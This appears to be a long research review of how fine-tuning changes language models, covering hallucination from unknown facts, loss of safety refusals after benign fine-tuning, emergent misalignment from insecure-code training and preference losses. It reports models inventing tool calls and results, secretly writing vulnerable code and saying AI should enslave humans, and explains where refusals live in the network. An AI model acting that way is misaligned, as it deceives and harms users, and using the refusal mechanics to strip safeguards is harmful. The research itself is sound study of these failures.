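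They could check the assumption directly on the digits. They chose 20 images of each digit, computed *K* for every pair of images, and tracked it over 1,000 passes through the training data. The first 30 or so passes were messy. After that, the overall size of *K* still changed considerably, but the ranking of which digits most influenced which others stayed relatively stable. They consider the last 200 passes, when *K* was changing far less than at first, the closest match to fine-tuning, which also starts from a network that has already learned a lot.

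For a language model, computing *K* takes far too much work, since each pair of tokens requires multiplying two matrices whose sides are the size of the vocabulary and the number of parameters. Ren and Sutherland instead calculated a lower bound from quantities that they could measure:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta \log \pi \rVert^2}{\lVert A \rVert^2 \, \lVert G \rVert^2} \le \eta^2 \lVert K \rVert^2$$

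The double bars stand for the overall size of a matrix or list. The bound divides the observed change in the predictions by the size of the other two terms, so what remains must come from *K* and the learning rate. This bound and a second measure, whether the log-probabilities went up or down on average, both stayed relatively stable during SFT for several kinds of training response.

This is much weaker evidence than the digit experiment provides. The true size of *K* can change while a lower bound stays flat. The bound is also calculated from the changes in probability that the theory is supposed to explain, so it tests whether those changes are regular more than what causes them. A single number for size also leaves out direction, which determined how the probability of the scrambled text changed.

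The language models in these tests were also small. In a large model, similarity could be less stable over a long run on a new task, or more stable if fine-tuning changes the model less. For now, the formula is a well-founded description of one small training step. The account of whole training runs is a plausible extension that fits the curves it was built to explain.

### When the effect should be strong or weak

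The effect should be strong when the good and bad answers are nearly identical, because almost everything the model learns from the good answer also applies to the bad one. This fits the math experiment by Pang and colleagues, where the probability of incorrect solutions rose along with that of correct solutions to the same problems.

When a good and a bad answer are identical up to the token where the bad one goes wrong, SFT also pushes against the bad answer. There, it lowers the bad token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so a mistake the model makes half the time gets a substantial push and one it makes once in a thousand times gets almost none. But the bad answer's probability is the product of all its token probabilities, and this push lowers only one of them. If the shared text is long and still has room to become more probable, its gain can easily outweigh that reduction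 and make the bad answer more likely overall.

The effect should be stronger when the domain or format is new to the model, as when Hong and colleagues trained a plain pretrained model on dialogue, because the model then has much to learn that good and bad answers share. It should be weaker in a model that already writes in the desired style. If the style in the worked example had started at a probability of 0.9, the good and bad answers would each have started at 0.45. Raising the style to 0.95 and the good branch to 0.7 would then have lowered the bad answer to about 0.29.

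The probability of similar bad answers should also be more likely to rise when training is short, particularly in a single pass over a varied dataset, where every example shares the style but each specific answer appears only once.

The effect should be weak when the good and bad answers share little beyond the question, as with the very short science answers in Hamdan and Yuret's test.

These predictions fit the experiments, but the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate any one cause. A more direct test would break down the change in each rejected response's log-probability by token, separating the words it shares with the chosen response, the first token where the two differ, and everything after that. If shared style is the cause, most of the gain should come from words that would fit equally well in either answer, while the words that make the answer bad should gain little or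 become less likely. The published curves for rejected responses combine all the tokens into one number per response.

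## Can supervised fine-tuning make a model invent more facts?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make a model invent more facts, at least when the model trains for long enough on facts it did not already know. In several experiments, such training led models to give wrong answers to questions they used to get right. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. SFT may also cause hallucinations by making the answer to one question more probable as a reply to a different one. The evidence for this is much weaker because it comes from log-probabilities, not from text that models wrote.

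### Answers borrowed from other questions

Ren and Sutherland only hypothesize that a fine-tuned model might answer question A with all or part of the answer to question B. They base this on a steady rise in the probability the model gives to answering one training question with the answer to another. The probability of answers from outside the training set, which are just as unrelated to question A, rose only briefly, so the steady rise seems to come from training on the answer to B itself, not just from its style.

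However, the log-probability of the whole answer can rise without the model becoming more likely to start giving it. In this measurement, the model is given all the earlier tokens of the answer when it predicts each token. After several passes over the training data, it can probably continue the answer to question B from memory once it has the opening words, whatever question it was asked. Suppose the first five tokens of that answer have a total log-probability of −25 as a reply to question A, and the rest have −90. If training changes these to −27 and −45, the log-probability of the whole answer rises from −115 to −72, but the model is less likely to begin it.

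The model could still borrow from the answer to B midway through a reply, if it wrote a phrase that also occurs in that answer and continued from there. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, the effect should be stronger when the two questions are similar. Its example is a request for Python code that uses the scikit-learn library to calculate an F1 score, a measure of classifier performance. The model's code imports a function called "fscore", which the library does not contain, although people use the word in online discussions of the library. The model has plausibly used a familiar term in the wrong place, but it probably learned the term from pretraining text, so the example doesn't show that SFT makes such mistakes more common.

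*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related finding by Sun and colleagues from the same year. After a model learned new facts, the names that served as answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. This supports the idea of borrowing, but it is again a result about token probabilities.

### Facts the model does not know

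The people or models that write training answers often know things that the model in training does not. Training on their answers might teach it to state facts it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this conjecture, which was already common, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

The researchers started with the pretrained version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and used short factual questions built from the Wikidata knowledge base, such as where a place is or who founded an organization. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt they collected 17 answers, one by always taking the most likely next token and 16 by random sampling, which gave 170 answers per question.

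The researchers classed a fact as unknown if none of the model's 170 answers was correct (36% of the questions). For instance, the model never placed Benedict in Hubbard County. They classed a fact as highly known if the model's most likely answer was correct with all ten prompts (24%), maybe known if it was correct with only some of them (23%), and weakly known if only sampled answers were ever correct (17%).

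Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts. They tested it on questions about other facts, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point of best accuracy on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts. Removing them from the dataset made almost no difference to test accuracy at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned them all, and they lowered test accuracy considerably. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained only on highly known facts scored 98.7% and 98.4%, so long training alone did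 not cause the drop.

A simple linear formula fits the test accuracy, in percent, across datasets and lengths of training:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here *N* is the number of known or unknown training examples that the model has learned, and |*D*| is the size of the dataset. If unknown facts make up half the dataset, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. On seven kinds of question absent from training, the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller but still negative, at −3.0. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded an organization.

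These results come from answers that the model generated, unlike the evidence for borrowed answers. However, they cover only one model and very short answers. Later studies have addressed some of these limitations.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested on other highly known facts. In the smallest model, test accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two passes over the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

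Accuracy fell less when the training data was ordinary. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level any of their runs reached, but only 2.6 points below its starting level. The second figure matters more to a developer who wants to know whether SFT made the model less accurate.

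How unknown facts are spread across the data may also matter more than their share. Dang and colleagues invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters about some of these people in an extra round of pretraining, so they knew which facts were new to it. When every fact of one type, such as field of study, in the fine-tuning data was new to the model, three passes over the data cut its accuracy on known facts of that type by more than half.

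Even a few unknown facts severely reduced accuracy if the dataset contained no known facts of the same type. When Dang and colleagues kept some known facts of that type, accuracy fell only gradually until most were unknown. They found the same pattern with real facts from the question set Gekhman and colleagues used, so the use of invented people alone probably doesn't explain it.

### Learned guessing or interference?

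Gekhman and colleagues took the harm to unrelated kinds of question as a sign that the model had learned to answer without a basis. Kaplan and colleagues tested this explanation against the alternative that new facts disturb stored facts the model represents similarly.

They fine-tuned models on made-up facts about two kinds of invented names. Some looked real, like "Bergadena", a fictional city that they placed in Greece, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42". As the number of realistic names grew, the model forgot more real facts, including facts about cities like Milan. The random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. This difference is evidence against the idea that training on unknown facts simply teaches the model to guess, because in that case both kinds of names should do similar harm.

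This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out learned guessing. A model could learn to guess only when a name looks like a random identifier, in which case it wouldn't guess about real cities. Kaplan and colleagues also count only wrong answers to questions that the model previously got right, while guessing matters most on questions it could never answer. On those questions, Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuned models imitate the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in their training data, according to both Gekhman and colleagues and Dang and colleagues. Interference may therefore explain why a model loses facts it knew, and learned guessing may explain how it responds to questions about facts it never knew.

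Dang and colleagues found that the harm spreads mainly through shared wording. They trained a model to reason about unknown facts and tested it on variants of the same task. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on variants with the same meaning but different wording. They also measured attention, which is the weight that the network gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. The model's attention to the person's name in the question fell, and this drop accompanied the drop in accuracy. When they added a penalty for changes in the attention layers' output, the model made fewer errors on known facts of the affected type.

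These findings make the two explanations more alike, since in both, training on one question changes the answer to a similar one. If a model says that Milan is in Greece after learning that Bergadena is there, it has reused the answer to a different question. An accuracy score only shows that the answer was wrong, so the next step would be to check how often wrong answers come from the training data.

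### Changing the answers or limiting the update

If unknown facts in the training answers cause the problem, developers can change those answers. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers containing those facts with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model trained on the changed answers answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right.

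The relabelling reduced wrong answers from 57% to about 22% of all questions, but it also reduced correct answers from 43% to about 36%. After 50 passes, the model trained with relabelling was still 61.8% accurate on the questions it answered, whereas the original model's accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. The relabelling removes both the new fact and the example of guessing, so its success is consistent with either explanation of the harm.

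Including some facts the model is unsure of can still help. In the same study, training only on maybe-known facts gave higher overall accuracy than training only on highly known ones (43.6% against 40.5%), because the model got better at recalling facts it knew less firmly.

Long answers are harder to correct because they mix known and unknown claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each training answer into separate claims and removed those that seemed to be outside the base model's knowledge. To compare several ways of doing this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 conversations and asked it for biographies of 500 people. An automated checker compared each claim with the person's Wikipedia page.

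| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Without claims to which the model gives low probability | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Without claims the model cannot recall when asked | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The probability filter cut the number of unsupported claims from roughly 9,000 to 6,100 and barely changed the number of supported ones. The recall test, which asks the base model several questions about each claim, cut unsupported claims to about 2,000, but the resulting model refused to write half the biographies. The biographies it did write contained about ten supported claims each, the same as before, although they were probably about better-known people. The model may also have learned some of its refusals by imitating the training data, since the rewriting step could replace an answer with a refusal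 when too little of the answer remained.

Becker and colleagues report that nearly all the biographies the model refused to write were of people about whom the ordinary model had made false claims. In a second test with a wider range of subjects, the model also refused some questions about well-known subjects.

Developers who want the model to learn new facts need another remedy. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model, which had learned the question format but none of the new facts. In their main experiment, this reduced the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new ones. Dang and colleagues instead trained the model on a small batch of known facts at the end. This restored much of the lost accuracy, even for types of fact that the batch did not cover.

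### Preference pairs that favor an honest "I can't"

Preference training can also target invention directly, with an honest reply as the chosen response and an invented one as the rejected response. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that use tools, which are outside programs such as a clock or a search engine. If someone asks for the current time in a village and the model has no clock, it may generate a fake call to one and report a made-up time.

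Yin and colleagues first measured how often models invent tools, using requests built around 296 tools. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another language model judged the replies. The researchers then used DPO to train ReCall-7B, which reinforcement learning had made better at using tools but much more prone to inventing them. They trained it on two kinds of pair. When the necessary tool was missing, the chosen response admitted it and the rejected one made up the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen response used it and the rejected one refused, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

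| Model | Invention rate, no tool | Invention rate, irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After it (ReCall-7B) | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO made the model far more honest than a warning in the prompt did. It reversed about 62% of the increase in invention that came with reinforcement learning, but it also reversed nearly half of the improvement on tool tasks. The preference pairs that discouraged needless refusals did not prevent this loss. Even after DPO, the model invented tools more often than it had before reinforcement learning.

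These rates come from replies the model wrote, so they show a change in behavior, not just a wider preference margin. They don't show that preference training works better than SFT, because Yin and colleagues did not train a model on the chosen responses alone. The "I don't know" experiment suggests that honest examples can help a good deal without any rejected responses. Tool use is also a special case, since the prompt shows which tools the model has, whereas a question about Benedict doesn't indicate whether the model can answer it correctly.

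For ordinary facts, the choice of preference pairs could matter as much as the method. Gekhman and colleagues point out that DPO may also introduce new knowledge, but they left this possibility for later work. If the chosen response gives a correct answer that the model doesn't know, raising its probability could do the same harm as SFT on an unknown fact. Using "I don't know" as the chosen response avoids this risk, but it can teach the model to withhold answers it does know.

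## Why can ordinary task training make a model refuse harmful requests less often?

Before releasing a chatbot, developers usually train it to decline requests for help with things like fraud, weapons or abuse. Other people then often fine-tune the released model on their own data, for example to answer customers' questions. This fine-tuning can make the model comply with requests it used to refuse, even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

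Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained both models on Alpaca and on Dolly, another general instruction dataset, and also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. Each run made one pass over the data, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share rated 5.

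| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Qi and colleagues kept each dataset's system prompt the same before and after training, so the prompts can't explain the increases.

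These rates measure behavior, but they aren't quite refusal rates, because a reply rated 3 doesn't count towards them even though it isn't a clean refusal.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the models less safe, but extra passes over Alpaca did not necessarily. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected.

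### How much the results depend on the setup

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how repeatable such measurements are. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from Alpaca or Dolly and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. They ran every setup five times with different random seeds, the numbers that control the random choices in training. They then used another language model to judge how many of the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark each saved copy fulfilled.

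Training on either dataset substantially raised the share of requests that both models fulfilled, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes over Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Replies from a single trained model also varied. Given the same request to insult Asian students twice, one model rebuked the user in one reply and wrote xenophobic abuse in the other. A difference of a few percentage points between two papers that each report one run may therefore be due to chance.

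These percentages also overstate how much dangerous text the models write. SORRY-Bench includes requests for medical and legal advice, and the judge counted one harmless sentence about the economy as fulfilling a request for political insults.

Fraser and colleagues also describe both models as instruction-tuned, but they link to versions that have only been pretrained. If they used those versions, part of the increase may come from a model learning to answer questions at all, rather than losing its tendency to refuse.

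They got the opposite result with GPT-4o-mini, which fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after they trained it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards during or after training, which would make the service poorly suited to studying the effect.

Two papers from autumn 2026 report very different results for the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Offset Learning*, 2026) trained it on a cleaned version of Alpaca, and the model's average harmfulness score on one benchmark rose only from 1.01 to 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. Guo, Chen and colleagues (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026) trained it on 100 Alpaca examples, and the model's share of unsafe replies to harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

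The most likely reason is that the two groups changed the model to different degrees. Wang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Guo and colleagues updated every parameter and made five passes over the data. They also tried LoRA, and training on 100 examples this way did not make the same model refuse less often. The next table shows their results for Alpaca and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

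| Model and method | Unsafe replies: before / 100 examples / 5,000 examples | MMLU score: before / 100 examples / 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all parameters | 6.2% / 75.4% / 71.2% | 68.6% / 55.0% / 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% / 2.4% / 44.8% | 68.6% / 68.2% / 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all parameters | 7.3% / 63.6% / 57.9% | 74.3% / 69.7% / 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% / 4.5% / 9.1% | 74.3% / 74.2% / 71.7% |

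Guo and colleagues conclude that safety is much more fragile than general ability. Their LoRA run with 5,000 examples is better evidence for this than the runs that updated all of Llama's parameters. In the LoRA run, unsafe replies rose to 44.8% while the MMLU score fell by only about 3 points. Updating all the parameters damaged the model's general ability as well as its refusals. Its MMLU score fell by almost 14 points after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it was close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

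### Losing a behavior the model had already learned

This effect differs from the rise in rejected responses described earlier. In that case, SFT on a warm reply makes a blunt reply to the same training prompt more probable, whereas the harmful requests in these safety tests appear nowhere in the training data. Earlier training also taught the model to refuse, and the new training undoes some of that. In this respect the effect is more like forgetting where Milan is after learning about Bergadena.

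Preference training can also make a model refuse unsafe requests less often, as it did in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, but their training pairs did contain unsafe requests.

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful might work against its training to be harmless. An experiment by Fraser and colleagues shows that fine-tuning is not enough by itself to cause the problem. They had Llama answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions and then trained it on its own answers. The resulting model was far less harmful than one trained on the datasets' answers, and after one pass over its own Dolly answers it was slightly safer than before fine-tuning.

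This may be because a model already gives fairly high probability to text it wrote itself, which makes the error term in the earlier formula smaller, so training on that text changes the model's parameters less. As before, it is uncertain which version of Llama was used.

### The opening words of a reply

One explanation is that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. A model usually continues a reply the way it started, refusing after "I can't help" and giving the second step of a set of instructions after the first. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* and other later papers credit this idea to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). The 2024 paper proposes a fine-tuning loss that protects the model's early-token probabilities to make its safety training harder to circumvent.

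Task data could easily disturb these openings, because every example begins with an answer and none with a refusal. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 95% of the time for a harmful request and 1% of the time for a harmless one. If training raises the logits of answering openings by 3 relative to refusing ones for both requests, the chance of a refusal falls from 95% to about 49% for the harmful request and from 1% to 0.05% for the harmless one. A developer who tests the model only on harmless tasks would not notice that it refuses harmful requests less often. In a real model the shift would vary between requests, but the features of different contexts are often similar enough for some of it to carry over.

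Guo and colleagues found that the opening of a reply strongly affects whether the reply is safe. They gave two versions of Llama extra safety training, one with 256 examples and the other with 10,000, and then fine-tuned both on 100 Alpaca examples. When they made every reply begin with a fixed apology, the share of unsafe replies fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained on 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version trained on 10,000.

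The first version still gave unsafe answers to about a third of the requests after apologizing, so the opening doesn't fully determine whether a reply is safe. Refusal training can also affect tokens beyond the opening, and how much depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses at each position. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with a version that trains in stages.

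### A refusal signal that loses to a stronger one

Guo and colleagues looked for the change inside the network using the logit lens. A language model passes its internal state through a stack of layers and computes logits from the last layer's state. The logit lens computes logits from an earlier layer's state as if it were the last layer's. They applied it to harmful requests, just before the model writes its first token. At each layer, they compared the highest logit among a set of refusing tokens with the highest among a set of complying tokens.

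In the safety-trained model, the logits of refusal tokens rose above those of compliance tokens in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal logits still rose, but the compliance logits rose earlier and ended higher. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still represents the request as harmful but that this information no longer leads to a refusal, which they call a failure of routing.

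They then copied the internal state of the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the state at the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. A figure near 100% is expected wherever in the network the change occurred, because the model computes its first token directly from that state. The more informative result is that copying the state at earlier layers restored less, which suggests that the late layers contribute much of the change.

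Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the parameters. In one component of the last layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, while the same measure for correct answers to science questions rose only 1.2-fold. They see the increased sensitivity of refusals as the source of the fragility, but it may partly be a result of the lost refusals. They calculate sensitivity from gradients, and the gradient for a refusal tends to grow as the refusal becomes less probable.

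The speed of recovery also suggests that the fine-tuned model can still recognize harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ten examples of safe behavior were enough to bring unsafe replies back to 0%, and ten examples could hardly teach a model to recognize every kind of harmful request. The effect of the fixed apology is weaker evidence, since a model may follow "I'm sorry" with a refusal just because a refusal usually comes after those words.

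Other work has found that models can detect harm without refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of replies and examined the model's internal state there. That state distinguished harmful from harmless replies more clearly when the tokens were inserted later in the reply.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) studied three models that take speech as input. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings suppressed refusals in the late layers, although the models still detected harmful content. The result varied a lot with the training data. In one model, the share of harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 4.6% to 32.7% after training on a random three quarters of a dataset, but fell to 2.9% after training on a random half.

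Roh and colleagues say that fine-tuning a text model overwrites both its detection of harm and its refusal, which contradicts Guo and colleagues. The measurements by Guo and colleagues are more relevant here because they come from a text model. But Guo and colleagues used the logit lens to track refusal tokens, which is not quite the same as tracking whether the model recognizes harm.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few unusual examples cause most of the damage. Some earlier papers attribute it to examples that change the parameters in a similar direction to harmful data. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples least similar to harmful data in this way, the rate of unsafe replies still reached 53% or 67%, depending on how they ranked the examples, compared with 76% for random examples. Examples that resemble harmful data can therefore make the effect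 worse, but it also occurs without them.

### A shift in the boundary between refusing and complying

Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. If the training data contain a normal answer to such a question, the model learns to answer where it used to refuse. Wang and colleagues propose that this change can spread to requests that are actually harmful.

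An experiment used four sets of 100 harmless requests. The sets had the same answers but differed in how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the requests before training.

| Requests refused before training | Harmfulness after training (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The more often the model had refused, the more harmful it became, even though the training answers were identical. The error term would predict this. However, each result comes from a single run, so some of the differences between neighboring rows may be unreliable.

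In other experiments, the model started with a high refusal rate and still refused most harmful requests after training. It could fit the training answers by learning a narrow exception for the training requests. Wang and colleagues say they have not established the mechanism.

They also compared the changes in the model's parameters with those that harmful training data cause. Cosine similarity to the harmful changes was slightly higher than with ordinary data, at 0.13 against 0.04 for one harmful dataset and 0.23 against 0.20 for another. This is weak support because the comparison covers only the 5% of parameters, within certain parts of the network, where the two kinds of harmless training differed most.

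This explanation probably accounts for little of the effect of ordinary task data. Before training, the model refused only 3% of a sample of normal Alpaca instructions, so a random set of 100 would contain about three that it would refuse. That seems far too few to cause the collapse that Guo and colleagues observed. The explanation could account for more in fields like medicine or computer security, where many legitimate questions sound dangerous.

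The explanations are compatible, since a shift in the boundary could occur through changes in the late layers and affect the first words of the reply. To measure how much the shift contributes, researchers could remove from a task dataset every request that the safety-trained model refuses, train the model on the rest, and count how many harmful requests it no longer refuses.

### Narrow training on flawed answers

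The training answers discussed so far have been good ones. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that training on flawed answers to one narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated questions. The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026), added further experiments.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o judge the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model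 gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so learning to write code isn't enough to cause it. Models trained on the same insecure code didn't either if the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the code seems to reveal. An assistant that adds flaws without being asked seems to want to harm its user, but one that provides them for a lesson does not.

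They also cite work that found an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then becomes active on questions unrelated to code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training changed the model's internal activity in similar ways for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions. The model's internal activity on a test question before this training also helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

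The effect can also be stronger when the requested format resembles the training data. Betley and colleagues' models gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in the format of Python code, which is similar to what they were trained on.

The journal version also tracked the log-probability of misaligned answers while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct trained on secure or insecure code. For about the first 40 steps, the log-probability changed quickly in both runs, so it alone could not have shown which model was becoming misaligned. After that, it kept rising with insecure code but leveled off or fell with secure code.

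The effect extends beyond code and text. Gulati and Raval (*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, 2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma3-4B, on 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about photos of faces. They then asked it unrelated test questions, took the worst of three replies to each, and had another model score that reply for misalignment from 0 to 100. The average score was 71 for questions with images and 41 for questions with text alone. The original model averaged about 1 on the image questions. Further training on harmless examples reduced the misalignment but did not remove it.

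Emergent misalignment probably has a different cause from the loss of refusals after harmless training. It depends on something wrong in the training answers, since training on secure code in the same format did not produce it. It can also occur in a model that has no safety training to lose. Betley and colleagues found it after training a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been through pretraining on insecure code. They warn that the exact rates for this model are uncertain, because they had to put the questions inside a coding task, where misaligned answers are hard to distinguish from insecure code.

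Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, but they gave harmful answers to innocent questions. Models that Betley and colleagues trained to comply with harmful requests did not show this broad misalignment. A developer who checks only whether a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

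## How does a preference loss push the rejected response down?

The SFT loss has no term for the rejected response, so it can lower that response's probability only as a side effect. A preference loss includes the rejected response and trains the model to make it less probable, at least relative to the chosen one. Preference losses differ in how strongly they push the rejected response down, when that push weakens, and whether they also train the model to write the chosen response.

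### A penalty on single tokens

An early and very direct penalty had nothing to do with preferences. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their standard model always took the most likely next token, 43% of the n-grams (short runs of tokens) in its text were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They added a penalty to the usual loss at each position:

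$$L_t = -\log p(y_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c)\big)$$

Here $C_t$ is a set of unwanted tokens and α sets the strength of the penalty. The term −log(1 − *p*) is zero when an unwanted token has probability 0 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. In the simplest version, $C_t$ contains every token that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next one.

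In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, one SFT step on the first token cut the second token's probability from 0.24 to 0.16. If the second token is also on the unwanted list and α is 1, the same step lowers its logit twice as far, and its probability drops to 0.11.

In another version, the model generates a continuation, and the penalty applies to any of its tokens that are part of a repeated n-gram. This greatly reduced repetition in fewer than 1,500 updates.

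Repetition is easy to detect token by token, but the fault in a rejected response usually isn't. In the blunt reply to the nervous speaker, "practice your slides" and "get some sleep" are good advice. A developer would have to decide which tokens make the reply blunt.

Applying the same penalty to the whole response doesn't work either. It pushes the log-probability down with strength *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the response. A response with a log-probability of −110 has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, so the push would be practically zero.

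A developer could instead minimize the log-probability of the rejected response directly, but that push never weakens, however improbable the response becomes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues tried this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), while also maximizing the log-probability of the chosen response. When summarizing Reddit posts, the model produced mostly meaningless text, including one summary that repeated the word "when" over and over. The unlimited downward push had caused repetition, the problem unlikelihood training was meant to fix.

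### From a reward model to DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach behind InstructGPT, uses the rejected responses only to train the reward model, which learns to score the chosen response in each pair higher. The reinforcement learning that follows maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where *r* is the reward. The second term is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. In this stage a rejected response from the dataset has no term of its own. Its probability falls if the model writes similar responses and they score badly.

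DPO reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about which model would maximize this expression:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. *Z* rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

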